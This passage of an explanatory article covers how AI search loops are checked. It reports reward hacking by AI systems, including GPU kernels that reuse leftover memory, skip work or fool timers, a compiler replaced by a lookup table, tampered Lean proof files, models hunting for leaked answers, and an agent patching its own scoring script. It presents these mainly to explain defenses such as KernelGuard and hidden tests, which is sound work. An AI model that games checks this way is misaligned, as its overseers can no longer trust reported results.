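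g(x) = e − sin²(πx/h), where e is a number between 0 and 1.

At every multiple of h the sine is zero, so g equals e and passes. Midway between two multiples the sine is 1 or −1, so g equals e − 1, which is negative. With e = 0.01, the function passes every test but is negative over about 94% of its domain. Halving the spacing between test points catches this function but not the same function with h/2 in place of h, which a search can find just as easily.

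A proven limit on how steeply the function can change lets a checker rule out negative values between tested points. Every point is within h/2 of a tested point, so if the slope stays between −L and L, the function's value there is at most Lh/2 lower than at that tested point. A checker that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every tested point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. The function g fails this test because its slope reaches π/h, so it would need a value of at least π/2, or about 1.57, at every tested point, and it never exceeds 1. The stricter test also rejects some functions that are never negative, such as one that touches zero at a tested point, but a finer spacing reduces the required margin.

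Restricting the candidates can make the test exact. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried their first problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The integral in that problem compares a function with a shifted copy of itself. For a step function, the integral changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so its minimum always occurs at a whole-step shift, which the code can test.

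### Turning a score into a proof

Rounding can make a checker wrong even when it tests the right condition. One of the 67 problems concerns an uncertainty principle, which limits how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) can both become nonnegative and stay that way. The search looked for a polynomial that, when multiplied by a bell curve, gives a function that does this as close to the origin as possible. A bell curve is always positive, so the code only had to find the last place where the polynomial changes sign. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits of each number, so rounding can hide a sign change. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast, "leaky" floating-point verifier with a slower one that used rational arithmetic, storing numbers as exact fractions.

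Exact arithmetic can establish that a bound is correct, but not that it is new. Novikov and colleagues presented a bound of 0.3521 for this problem as an improvement on 0.3523, where lower is better. Georgiev and colleagues list an earlier bound of 0.32831 by other mathematicians, and an unpublished one of 0.3102.

AlphaEvolve was used to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its evaluation code rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest integer or half-integer, then checked whether the rounded method multiplied matrices exactly. One method that passed multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best.

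The kissing number is the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. To check an arrangement, the code added up the overlaps between spheres. A total of exactly zero would prove the arrangement valid, but rounding often leaves a tiny remainder. Because even a small overlap makes an arrangement invalid, accepting a nonzero total requires a theorem that turns a nearly valid arrangement into a valid one. Georgiev and colleagues had such theorems, so they accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰.

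For 11 dimensions, Novikov and colleagues proved a lemma that removes the need for a tolerance. It applies to any set of points, none at the origin, in which every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin. In the triangle that any two of these points form with the origin, the side between them is at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. Spheres placed in those two directions therefore cannot overlap. AlphaEvolve found 593 such points with integer coordinates, which raised the best known lower bound by one. Checking the arrangement takes only integer comparisons over 175,528 pairs of points.

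In a problem about placing points evenly on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸, without a theorem guaranteeing that an exact solution lies nearby. They describe the results as high-precision candidates and leave that proof to future work. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) face a similar limit in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, where they ask models for exact formulas for constants known only numerically. Their checker usually requires agreement to 20 digits, while the prompt shows at most five, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the number. A match is strong evidence, but two different numbers can share 20 digits, so they treat these formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

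The moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest rigid shape that can get around a corner, required more elaborate precautions. The three-dimensional version uses a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path of small shifts and rotations, and the code started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that would hit a wall along the way. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control over thousands of steps, so the researchers divided the shape into small cells, kept each movement very small, and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. The researchers estimate the shape's actual volume at 1.84, about 0.03 above the guaranteed minimum.

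### From tested cases to all cases

A checker can score every case it tests exactly and still miss failures on cases it doesn't test. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square in each row and column uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that handles a grid of any size n, but scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36 or 2025. The search found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, using n + 2√n − 3 tiles, or 2,112 for the olympiad grid, where an easy construction takes 4,048. On other sizes, one such program was optimal for some and worse for the rest. Any test on chosen inputs has this weakness, including ordinary software tests.

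A mathematical proof can cover cases that testing leaves out. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. In the finite-field version, coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, so a d-dimensional space has only p^d points and a computer can count the points in any set. Georgiev and colleagues scored each construction on many large primes, but success on those primes does not show that the construction works for the others.

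In three dimensions, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions gives a Kakeya set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. When the search found a promising construction, the authors asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, for a proof and an exact formula for the size, and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. For one construction, another Google system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a formal one that the proof checker Lean could verify.

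Neither check was possible in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used the theory of elliptic curves and gave the size only up to an error term that grows like p^(3/2), so there was no exact number to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, which needed Lean's library to contain every ingredient already, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Whether the loop could rely on a machine to check a proof therefore depended on how much of the existing mathematics had already been formalized.

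### What a proof checker certifies

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so an evaluation function that scores one object is not enough. Lean, introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need to recheck proofs manually, and that Lean's large library lets people build on one another's work. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel is correct, no invalid proof of the formal statement can pass. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one someone intended to prove.

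The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for generating number sequences. Lean accepted it. According to the developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. According to Lean's release notes, proofs exploiting some of the recently fixed kernel bugs could also get past its Comparator tool unless a separately written checker examined them too. The risk is greater when a loop tries to prove a false statement, because no valid proof exists and any proof that passes must exploit a flaw.

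An AI system can also tamper with the file it submits rather than with the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, putting the real theorem after a command that makes Lean stop reading, and adding a false axiom that implies the result. The remedy is to prevent the system from changing the statement. For its benchmark of open problems, Epoch AI starts from a trusted copy of each statement and accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator.

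### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A valid proof of an unaltered formal statement can still miss the intended problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users, whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have "some issue". Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, later agreed that it had solved "a" version but not "the" version. The solved version had an olympiad-style proof, and the problem in the original 1996 paper remained open.

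Part of the difficulty comes from the original wording. Thomas Bloom, who curates the list, had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) puts problems that are ambiguous or false as written in the same category of defect as formal statements whose answer contradicts the written solution.

Some translation errors make a statement false, and these are easier to notice because no proof succeeds. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements in a project to formalize statistical learning theory, all of which repeated AI reviews had missed. The agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck it when a proof keeps failing.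 When a translation error instead makes a hard problem easier, as in Problem 124, the proof succeeds, and its surprising ease may be the only clue.

When a problem asks for an answer, a system can also pass the check by restating the question. If the task is to find all numbers whose square is 4, it could answer "the set of all numbers whose square is 4", and Lean would accept a proof that this is correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) prevents this by letting its prover propose a new answer only when the supplied candidates are all integers or decimals, and by requiring the new answer to be of the same type.

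Since Lean cannot compare a formal statement with its source, someone has to read both. Epoch AI took most of its statements from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind and used AI to formalize 17 more problems. Bloom reviewed each of those 17 translations. Reviewing statements is much less work than checking proofs, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof and needs checking only once, however many proofs a loop tries.

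### Conditions that limit a proof

Even when the formal statement is the intended one, its conditions determine how much the proof establishes. For example, mathematicians can ask whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. One version of the question lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, and another allows no force. A proof of blowup without a force would be the stronger result, because zero force counts as a smooth force, but a blowup that depends on a force does not show that the fluid would blow up by itself. A checker would accept a valid proof of either version without indicating which question it answers.

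Conditions matter just as much in software, and a summary can easily omit them. In a March 2026 talk, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026, *Lean*), said that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input". The theorem he displayed in May states that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, but it applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes. Two programs that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this property, so the theorem alone does not show that the library works as intended. The converted library had also passed its test suite.

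Other theorems rule out only one kind of failure. For example, a proof might show that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That covers far more inputs than testing usually could. But the proof wouldn't apply to larger inputs or to a multithreaded version, and the program could still compute the wrong result.

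## Executable tests: AI-written GPU kernels

Most software has no proof of correctness, but a loop can run tests instead. Code for graphics processors has become a popular trial for such loops because the goal of computing the same thing faster sounds simple.

### How a loop scores a kernel

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) Language models run the same few kernels over and over, so a faster kernel saves time and electricity. Few engineers know the hardware well enough to write one. Most researchers use PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations, while specialists write custom kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework.

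KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 250 PyTorch programs that range from single operations to whole neural networks. For each one, an AI system has to write a faster replacement. The verifier first runs the original and the replacement on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Adding numbers in a different order changes how a computer rounds them, so the outputs only have to agree within a small tolerance. If they do, the verifier times both programs and calculates

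speedup = time of the original / time of the replacement

A replacement that takes half as long scores 2.

Coding agents can now write GPU kernels well. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys conference with code written entirely by agents. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. On the 100 simplest tasks, its kernels ran 1.56 times as fast on average as the code from PyTorch's optimizer. An early system reported much larger gains, but partly by exploiting the test.

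### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated each PyTorch program into a working CUDA kernel, then tried to speed it up over ten rounds, proposing four new kernels in each. The prompt showed them up to five earlier kernels that had passed the comparison, ordered from slowest to fastest. The best kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. The announcement emphasized the best cases, which Import AI (2025) quoted as "speedups as high as 10—100x".

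After Sakana released its kernels, people outside the company tested them and found that one with an advertised speedup of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than PyTorch. A user who posts as main_horse helped trace the problem to how the evaluation code handled memory. The code ran the PyTorch version first, which left the correct answer in memory. A kernel that then received the same block of memory for its output could pass the verifier without doing any work, because the correct answer was already there. Skipping the computation also made the kernel appear extremely fast.

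Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results over a similar problem, in which the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. After the outside tests, Sakana apologized, said the system had found other exploits, and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the real improvement was closer to 10 to 100%, based on preliminary results.

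The revision is consistent with Ha's estimate. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13x for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49x. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

A few cheating kernels can distort the average speedup. If 97 kernels have a true speedup of 1.5 and three cheating ones score 100, the average is about 4.5, while the median is still 1.5. In Sakana's system, a cheating kernel that passed the comparison could also appear in later prompts as the fastest example to learn from.

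### How bad kernels pass

The original KernelBench tested each task on inputs of only one size and shape, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. Even kernels that give correct answers on other shapes may be fast only on the one they were tuned for. When Lange and colleagues timed their revised system's kernels on new shapes, the kernels for two simple operations lost much of their speed advantage, but a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept it.

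In some tasks the output hardly depended on the input. One of the largest speedups in Sakana's first paper, 112 times, was on a task that applies a convolution and then a group normalization, and takes the mean of the result. Group normalization shifts each group of numbers so that it averages zero. With the layer's adjustable settings at their usual starting values, the final mean is therefore about zero for every input. A kernel could skip the convolution and return zero, which may explain the speedup. This shortcut is mathematically valid for the task as written, but it would give wrong answers in a trained network whose settings had changed.

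*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, addressed such problems. It rewrote tasks whose steps canceled out and added an option to draw test inputs from several probability distributions, though the default is still a single bell curve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had dropped 43 tasks for flaws such as outputs smaller than the test's error tolerance. The lab instead repaired most of the flawed tasks and kept some unusual ones because real software uses similar operations.

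Leftover memory can also let a kernel pass when it doesn't return the reference answer. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), from a company that builds kernel-writing agents, describes a kernel that seemed 104 times faster than PyTorch but was reading garbage. It passed every check until the company added one that runs a kernel repeatedly and looks for changes in its output. Running the candidate before the reference can expose the trick in Sakana's case, because the correct answer isn't in memory yet. The update to KernelBench removed another source of leftover data by making recurrent networks take the information they carry between steps as an explicit input and return it as an output.

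Timing a GPU is error-prone because the main processor hands it work and moves on without waiting. If the clock stops before the GPU has finished, it measures little more than the handover. A kernel can cause this error by doing its work in a separate queue that the clock doesn't track. Timing can also mislead for very short tasks, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel can exceed the computation time. The Stanford group therefore enlarged the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One task went from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7.

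The group also recommends comparing each result with the physical limits of the chip. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations of this type per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices in and out of memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the calculation. If a kernel's measured time is below 0.138 milliseconds, it must have skipped work or interfered with the timing. This check misses a kernel that skips part of the work but still takes longer than 0.138 milliseconds.

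Some submissions contain a custom kernel but never call it, and run the standard PyTorch operation instead. Tests of output and speed also cannot detect this, because the output is correct and the measured time is accurate. Calling a good library function may be the right choice for someone who only wants fast code, but it is reward hacking when the goal is to produce a new kernel or to measure whether a model can write one. A rule-based check of the source code can catch it without running anything.

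KernelGuard combines several of these defenses. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues deployed it in public competitions to write kernels for AMD chips, where anyone could read the evaluation code (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). It uses rules for suspicious source code, checks against physical limits, and a language model that looks for new tricks. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into a rule that takes little compute to run and that people can inspect. Before the competitions adopted KernelGuard, 3.45% of submissions were hacks (4,889 of 141,800). Afterward, 0.37% were (152 of 40,998). The comparison has no control group. The counts also include only detected hacks, so the true rates may have been higher.

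The Stanford group warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It still advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the cycle of finding an exploit and repairing the test.

### Honest kernels that fail

Each added check can also reject legitimate work. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, the programmer Aaron Johnson describes entering a METR challenge to write a fast kernel for computing running totals. The language model Claude reviewed entries for cheating. Johnson added a standard setting that can reduce the time a kernel spends waiting for memory. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude's written review called it legitimate, but the system labeled it reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. The contradiction suggests a fault in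 how the system turned the review into a decision. The false rejection did little harm because the setting had made the kernel slightly slower. In a loop, the same fault could eliminate a useful optimization every time an agent proposed it.

Models are less reliable than tests at judging whether a kernel works. In their revised paper, Lange and colleagues tuned separate model-based verifiers to predict compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results. On small balanced sets of kernels, their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%. They still helped choose which half of each batch to run on the hardware. With this filter, the share of kernels that worked rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on the simpler of the system's two task types. Kernels that the models let through still had to pass the real tests, but any working kernels they rejected were never tested.

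### Gains that disappear in real use

A kernel can pass a genuine test and still be useless. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) measured how often this happens. The researchers let agents see one evaluation while optimizing their code, then scored that code on a hidden evaluation closer to real use. They later reprinted the study with a longer paper, *SpecBench* (2026).

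For 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a complete model that used the kernel. For ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems such as scheduling and packing, agents wrote C++ programs. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on every task for 100 steps, three times in each version of the experiment.

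Zhao and colleagues counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. On KernelBench, this meant a kernel that ran faster in isolation but failed in the complete model or did not speed up that model's training. They classified 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations as hacks. In runs without added safeguards, Claude had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT's ranking was the reverse (70.5% on KernelBench and 55.7% on ALE-Bench). The results therefore do not show that any one model is generally more prone to hacking than the others.

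These rates include more than cheating. Some edits do break the kernel for real use, for example by disabling the calculations that training depends on. But an honest improvement can also be too small to matter. If an operation takes a fraction r of the training time and a kernel makes it k times as fast, the speedup of the whole run is

1 / (1 − r + r/k)

Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 2% of the time makes training only 1% faster. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, and the kernel would then count as a hack. In the visible test, the selection effect can make an ordinary kernel look slightly faster than the original. The 73.8% is best read as the share of KernelBench optimizations whose apparent gain did not carry over, whatever the reason.

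Longer searches widened the difference between visible and real gains. The abstract reports that the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, but the body describes these figures as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. That would help explain why the final figure is below 73.8%, since a task with a real gain but no visible one lowers the difference without lowering the hacking rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the search finds most of the genuine improvements early and increasingly exploits the visible score later. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also rise if more tasks gained small, legitimate speedups that did not improve training.

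The researchers also had the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking, either at random steps or whenever the visible score reached a new high. If it found any, later prompts included a warning. The table shows hacking rates averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
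| At 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The benefit from reviewing 15% of steps may not replicate, since reviewing 10% or 20% did not help and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions. In every version, the loop still selected on the visible score, and the review only advised the agent. A later study with the same kernel evaluation, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), found that hacking became less common as an agent rewrote its own code.

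### Larger programs

SpecBench applies the idea of hidden tests to 30 larger projects, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests check the features in a written specification one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets of tests.

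All the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest difference between the two scores was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, although deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, and the parts did not work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, so at least some of the difference probably reflects a lack of skill.

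The clearest exploit came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. During one search, an agent wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The loop replaced the agent's compiler with this table because it scored higher, passing 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

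The researchers made the visible tests more like the hidden ones by adding tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Tests can show an agent which functionality is missing, but they help only if the agent is able to build it.

Test suites can also omit a whole category of behavior. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that passed an established suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the additional failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it could not detect this error.

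### Tests in software repositories

Developers of coding models often train them on problems from real software projects and reward them when the project's tests pass. A model can earn that reward by solving the problem or by finding the existing solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied which approach leading models try when the problems are new to them and the environment contains no answer. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

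Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The models' searches for answers that aren't there fit that explanation but don't establish where the habit came from. A solution found this way may be good code, since the project's own developers wrote it, but passing the tests with it doesn't show that the model can solve the problem itself. A training loop that rewards such a pass reinforces skill at finding existing answers, which doesn't help with problems nobody has solved. Even when a model derives its own solution and passes every test, the project's maintainers may not want to merge it.

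## Benchmarks: an agent that rewrites its own code

A benchmark combines results from many tasks into a single score, whereas a test suite checks one program. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems such as AI agents, which have no single correct output. When a propose-and-keep loop selects candidates by benchmark score, they are often changes to the agent itself. These changes are meant to improve the agent's performance on tasks outside the benchmark too.

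### How AIDE² grades an agent

The company Weco AI built AIDE² to improve agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives code and a way to score it, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It sees only public scores. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the inner agent's harness, which is the code that manages a language model's prompts, memory and search. The language models stay the same.

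To grade an inner agent a, the system runs it on T tasks from three fields: training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimization problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. For each task t, the agent submits one solution x̂_t, and the system scores it on private data. The grade is the average private score:

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r_t^priv(x̂_t)

The system runs each task several times to reduce noise. After k rewrites, the incumbent is the agent with the highest grade so far:

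a*_k = arg max g(a), over a in {a₀, a₁, …, a_k}

A rewrite therefore replaces the incumbent if its grade is higher by any margin at all.

The private data keep an inner agent from raising g by overfitting its code to the public scores. This mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on public scores. But the outer agent reads the grades of all earlier candidates, and the loop selects on them, so the outer loop's rewrites can still overfit to the fixed set of tasks used to compute g.

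### The eight-day run

In the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites over eight days. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The starting agent, AIDE₀, nearly always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, switches among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, making prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget covers more attempts.

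Some parts of AIDE₈₅ do nothing useful. For example, one rule penalizes scores far from the median of the top candidates, which is meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. The penalty never changes the ranking, so it has no effect on the agent's choice. Since the loop grades whole agents, it can keep a useless feature that was added alongside a useful one.

AIDE₈₅ also repaired part of its own evaluation. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, so the agent added a small patch. The Weco researchers note that it fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch probably made the score more accurate, but it may also have raised the agent's grade above those of earlier agents that did equally good work. An agent that can change how its work is scored could also make a harmful change. Karpathy's autoresearch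 loop avoids this risk by putting the evaluation code in a file the agent is not allowed to edit.

### Results on other benchmarks

Since the loop had selected on g, the researchers tested the agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Three resemble the selection tasks: ALE-Bench has optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, agents try to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection. The table shows mean scores with standard errors, and higher scores are better.

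| Benchmark | AIDE₀ (start) | AIDE₄₇ (midway) | AIDE₈₅ (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It clearly beat the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. The two tied on FML-Bench, and their difference on MLE-Bench was about one standard error. The weather result is striking but comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of improvements in every run, while the other two found something comparable at most once. The second half of the self-improvement run raised the grade but didn't improve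 results on every benchmark, since AIDE₄₇ did slightly better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four.

Reward hacking also fell, although the loop did not select for it. On 38 tests that compare a GPU kernel's isolated speedup with its speedup in real training, the rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, a difference of only three tests from AIDE₈₅. AIDE₈₅'s prompts remind the model that hidden data will determine the score, which may have helped, but the researchers did not identify which rewrites caused the change.

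In the main run, the outer agent was the human-built one, so the inner agent was not rewriting itself. The researchers tested self-rewriting separately in what they call the ignition test. They started six new runs from AIDE₄₇, with AIDE₄₇ itself as the outer agent in three and the human-built agent in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs led by AIDE₄₇ got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other runs, but the researchers call the test inconclusive because results varied so much between runs. The test therefore gives no evidence that improving an agent at research also makes it better at improving agents.

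### The best of many noisy scores

The researchers warn that noise compounds across the two loops. The inner agent's search varies from run to run, and the score of any solution it finds can vary too. A single noisy comparison can therefore replace the current agent with a worse one.

The selection effect, the upward bias in the winner's score, grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a loop tests 100 changes that have no effect, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 100 normally distributed values lies about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, so the best-scoring change appears to be an improvement of about 0.025. The bias would be about 0.015 with ten changes and 0.032 with a thousand. Averaging four independent scores for each change would halve these figures. Scoring the winner once more on fresh data removes the bias, because the new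 score does not include the luck that made it win.

A bias of 0.025 would be a third of the rise in AIDE²'s grade. The actual bias was probably smaller, because many rewrites were much worse than the incumbent and had little chance of winning by luck. The researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Suppose every rewrite were exactly as good as the starting agent, so that grades differed only by luck. The first rewrite would then have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the second a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over 99 rewrites, the expected number of acceptances is

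1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE²'s three runs accepted seven, two and four code changes, an average of 4.3. The size of the score increase in the main run and the results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence than these counts that the agent improved.

When candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, the best of 100 scores about 0.035 above average in this example, and half of that lead is real. A dispute over a public leaderboard was largely about how much of such a lead comes from luck.

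### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported, some companies could test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

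Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much chance could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants.

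LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, and that any provider could test variants privately if the site had capacity.

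The overlapping intervals show that chance can explain the difference between the copies. But a provider can benefit from chance by publishing the higher score. The intervals extended about 20 points in each direction. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would initially be rated about 20 points too high. LMArena's point about new votes is more persuasive. Once half of the votes behind a rating were cast after the selection, the bias is roughly half as large, and a rating based only on new votes would have none.

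LMArena also argued that private testing is beneficial because it helps companies find their best model. That is true to the extent that the variants differ in quality, but a variant can be better at winning votes on this site without being better in general, and new votes won't correct that. When Singh and colleagues added data from the site to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on the real leaderboard.

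The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public replies avoided the issue of companies choosing their best score. LMArena did promise to label such scores until enough new votes had arrived. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that it introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025, and Arena's April 2026 policy still includes it. The tag warns readers about the bias but does not remove the earlier votes.

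### When the test data also select the winner

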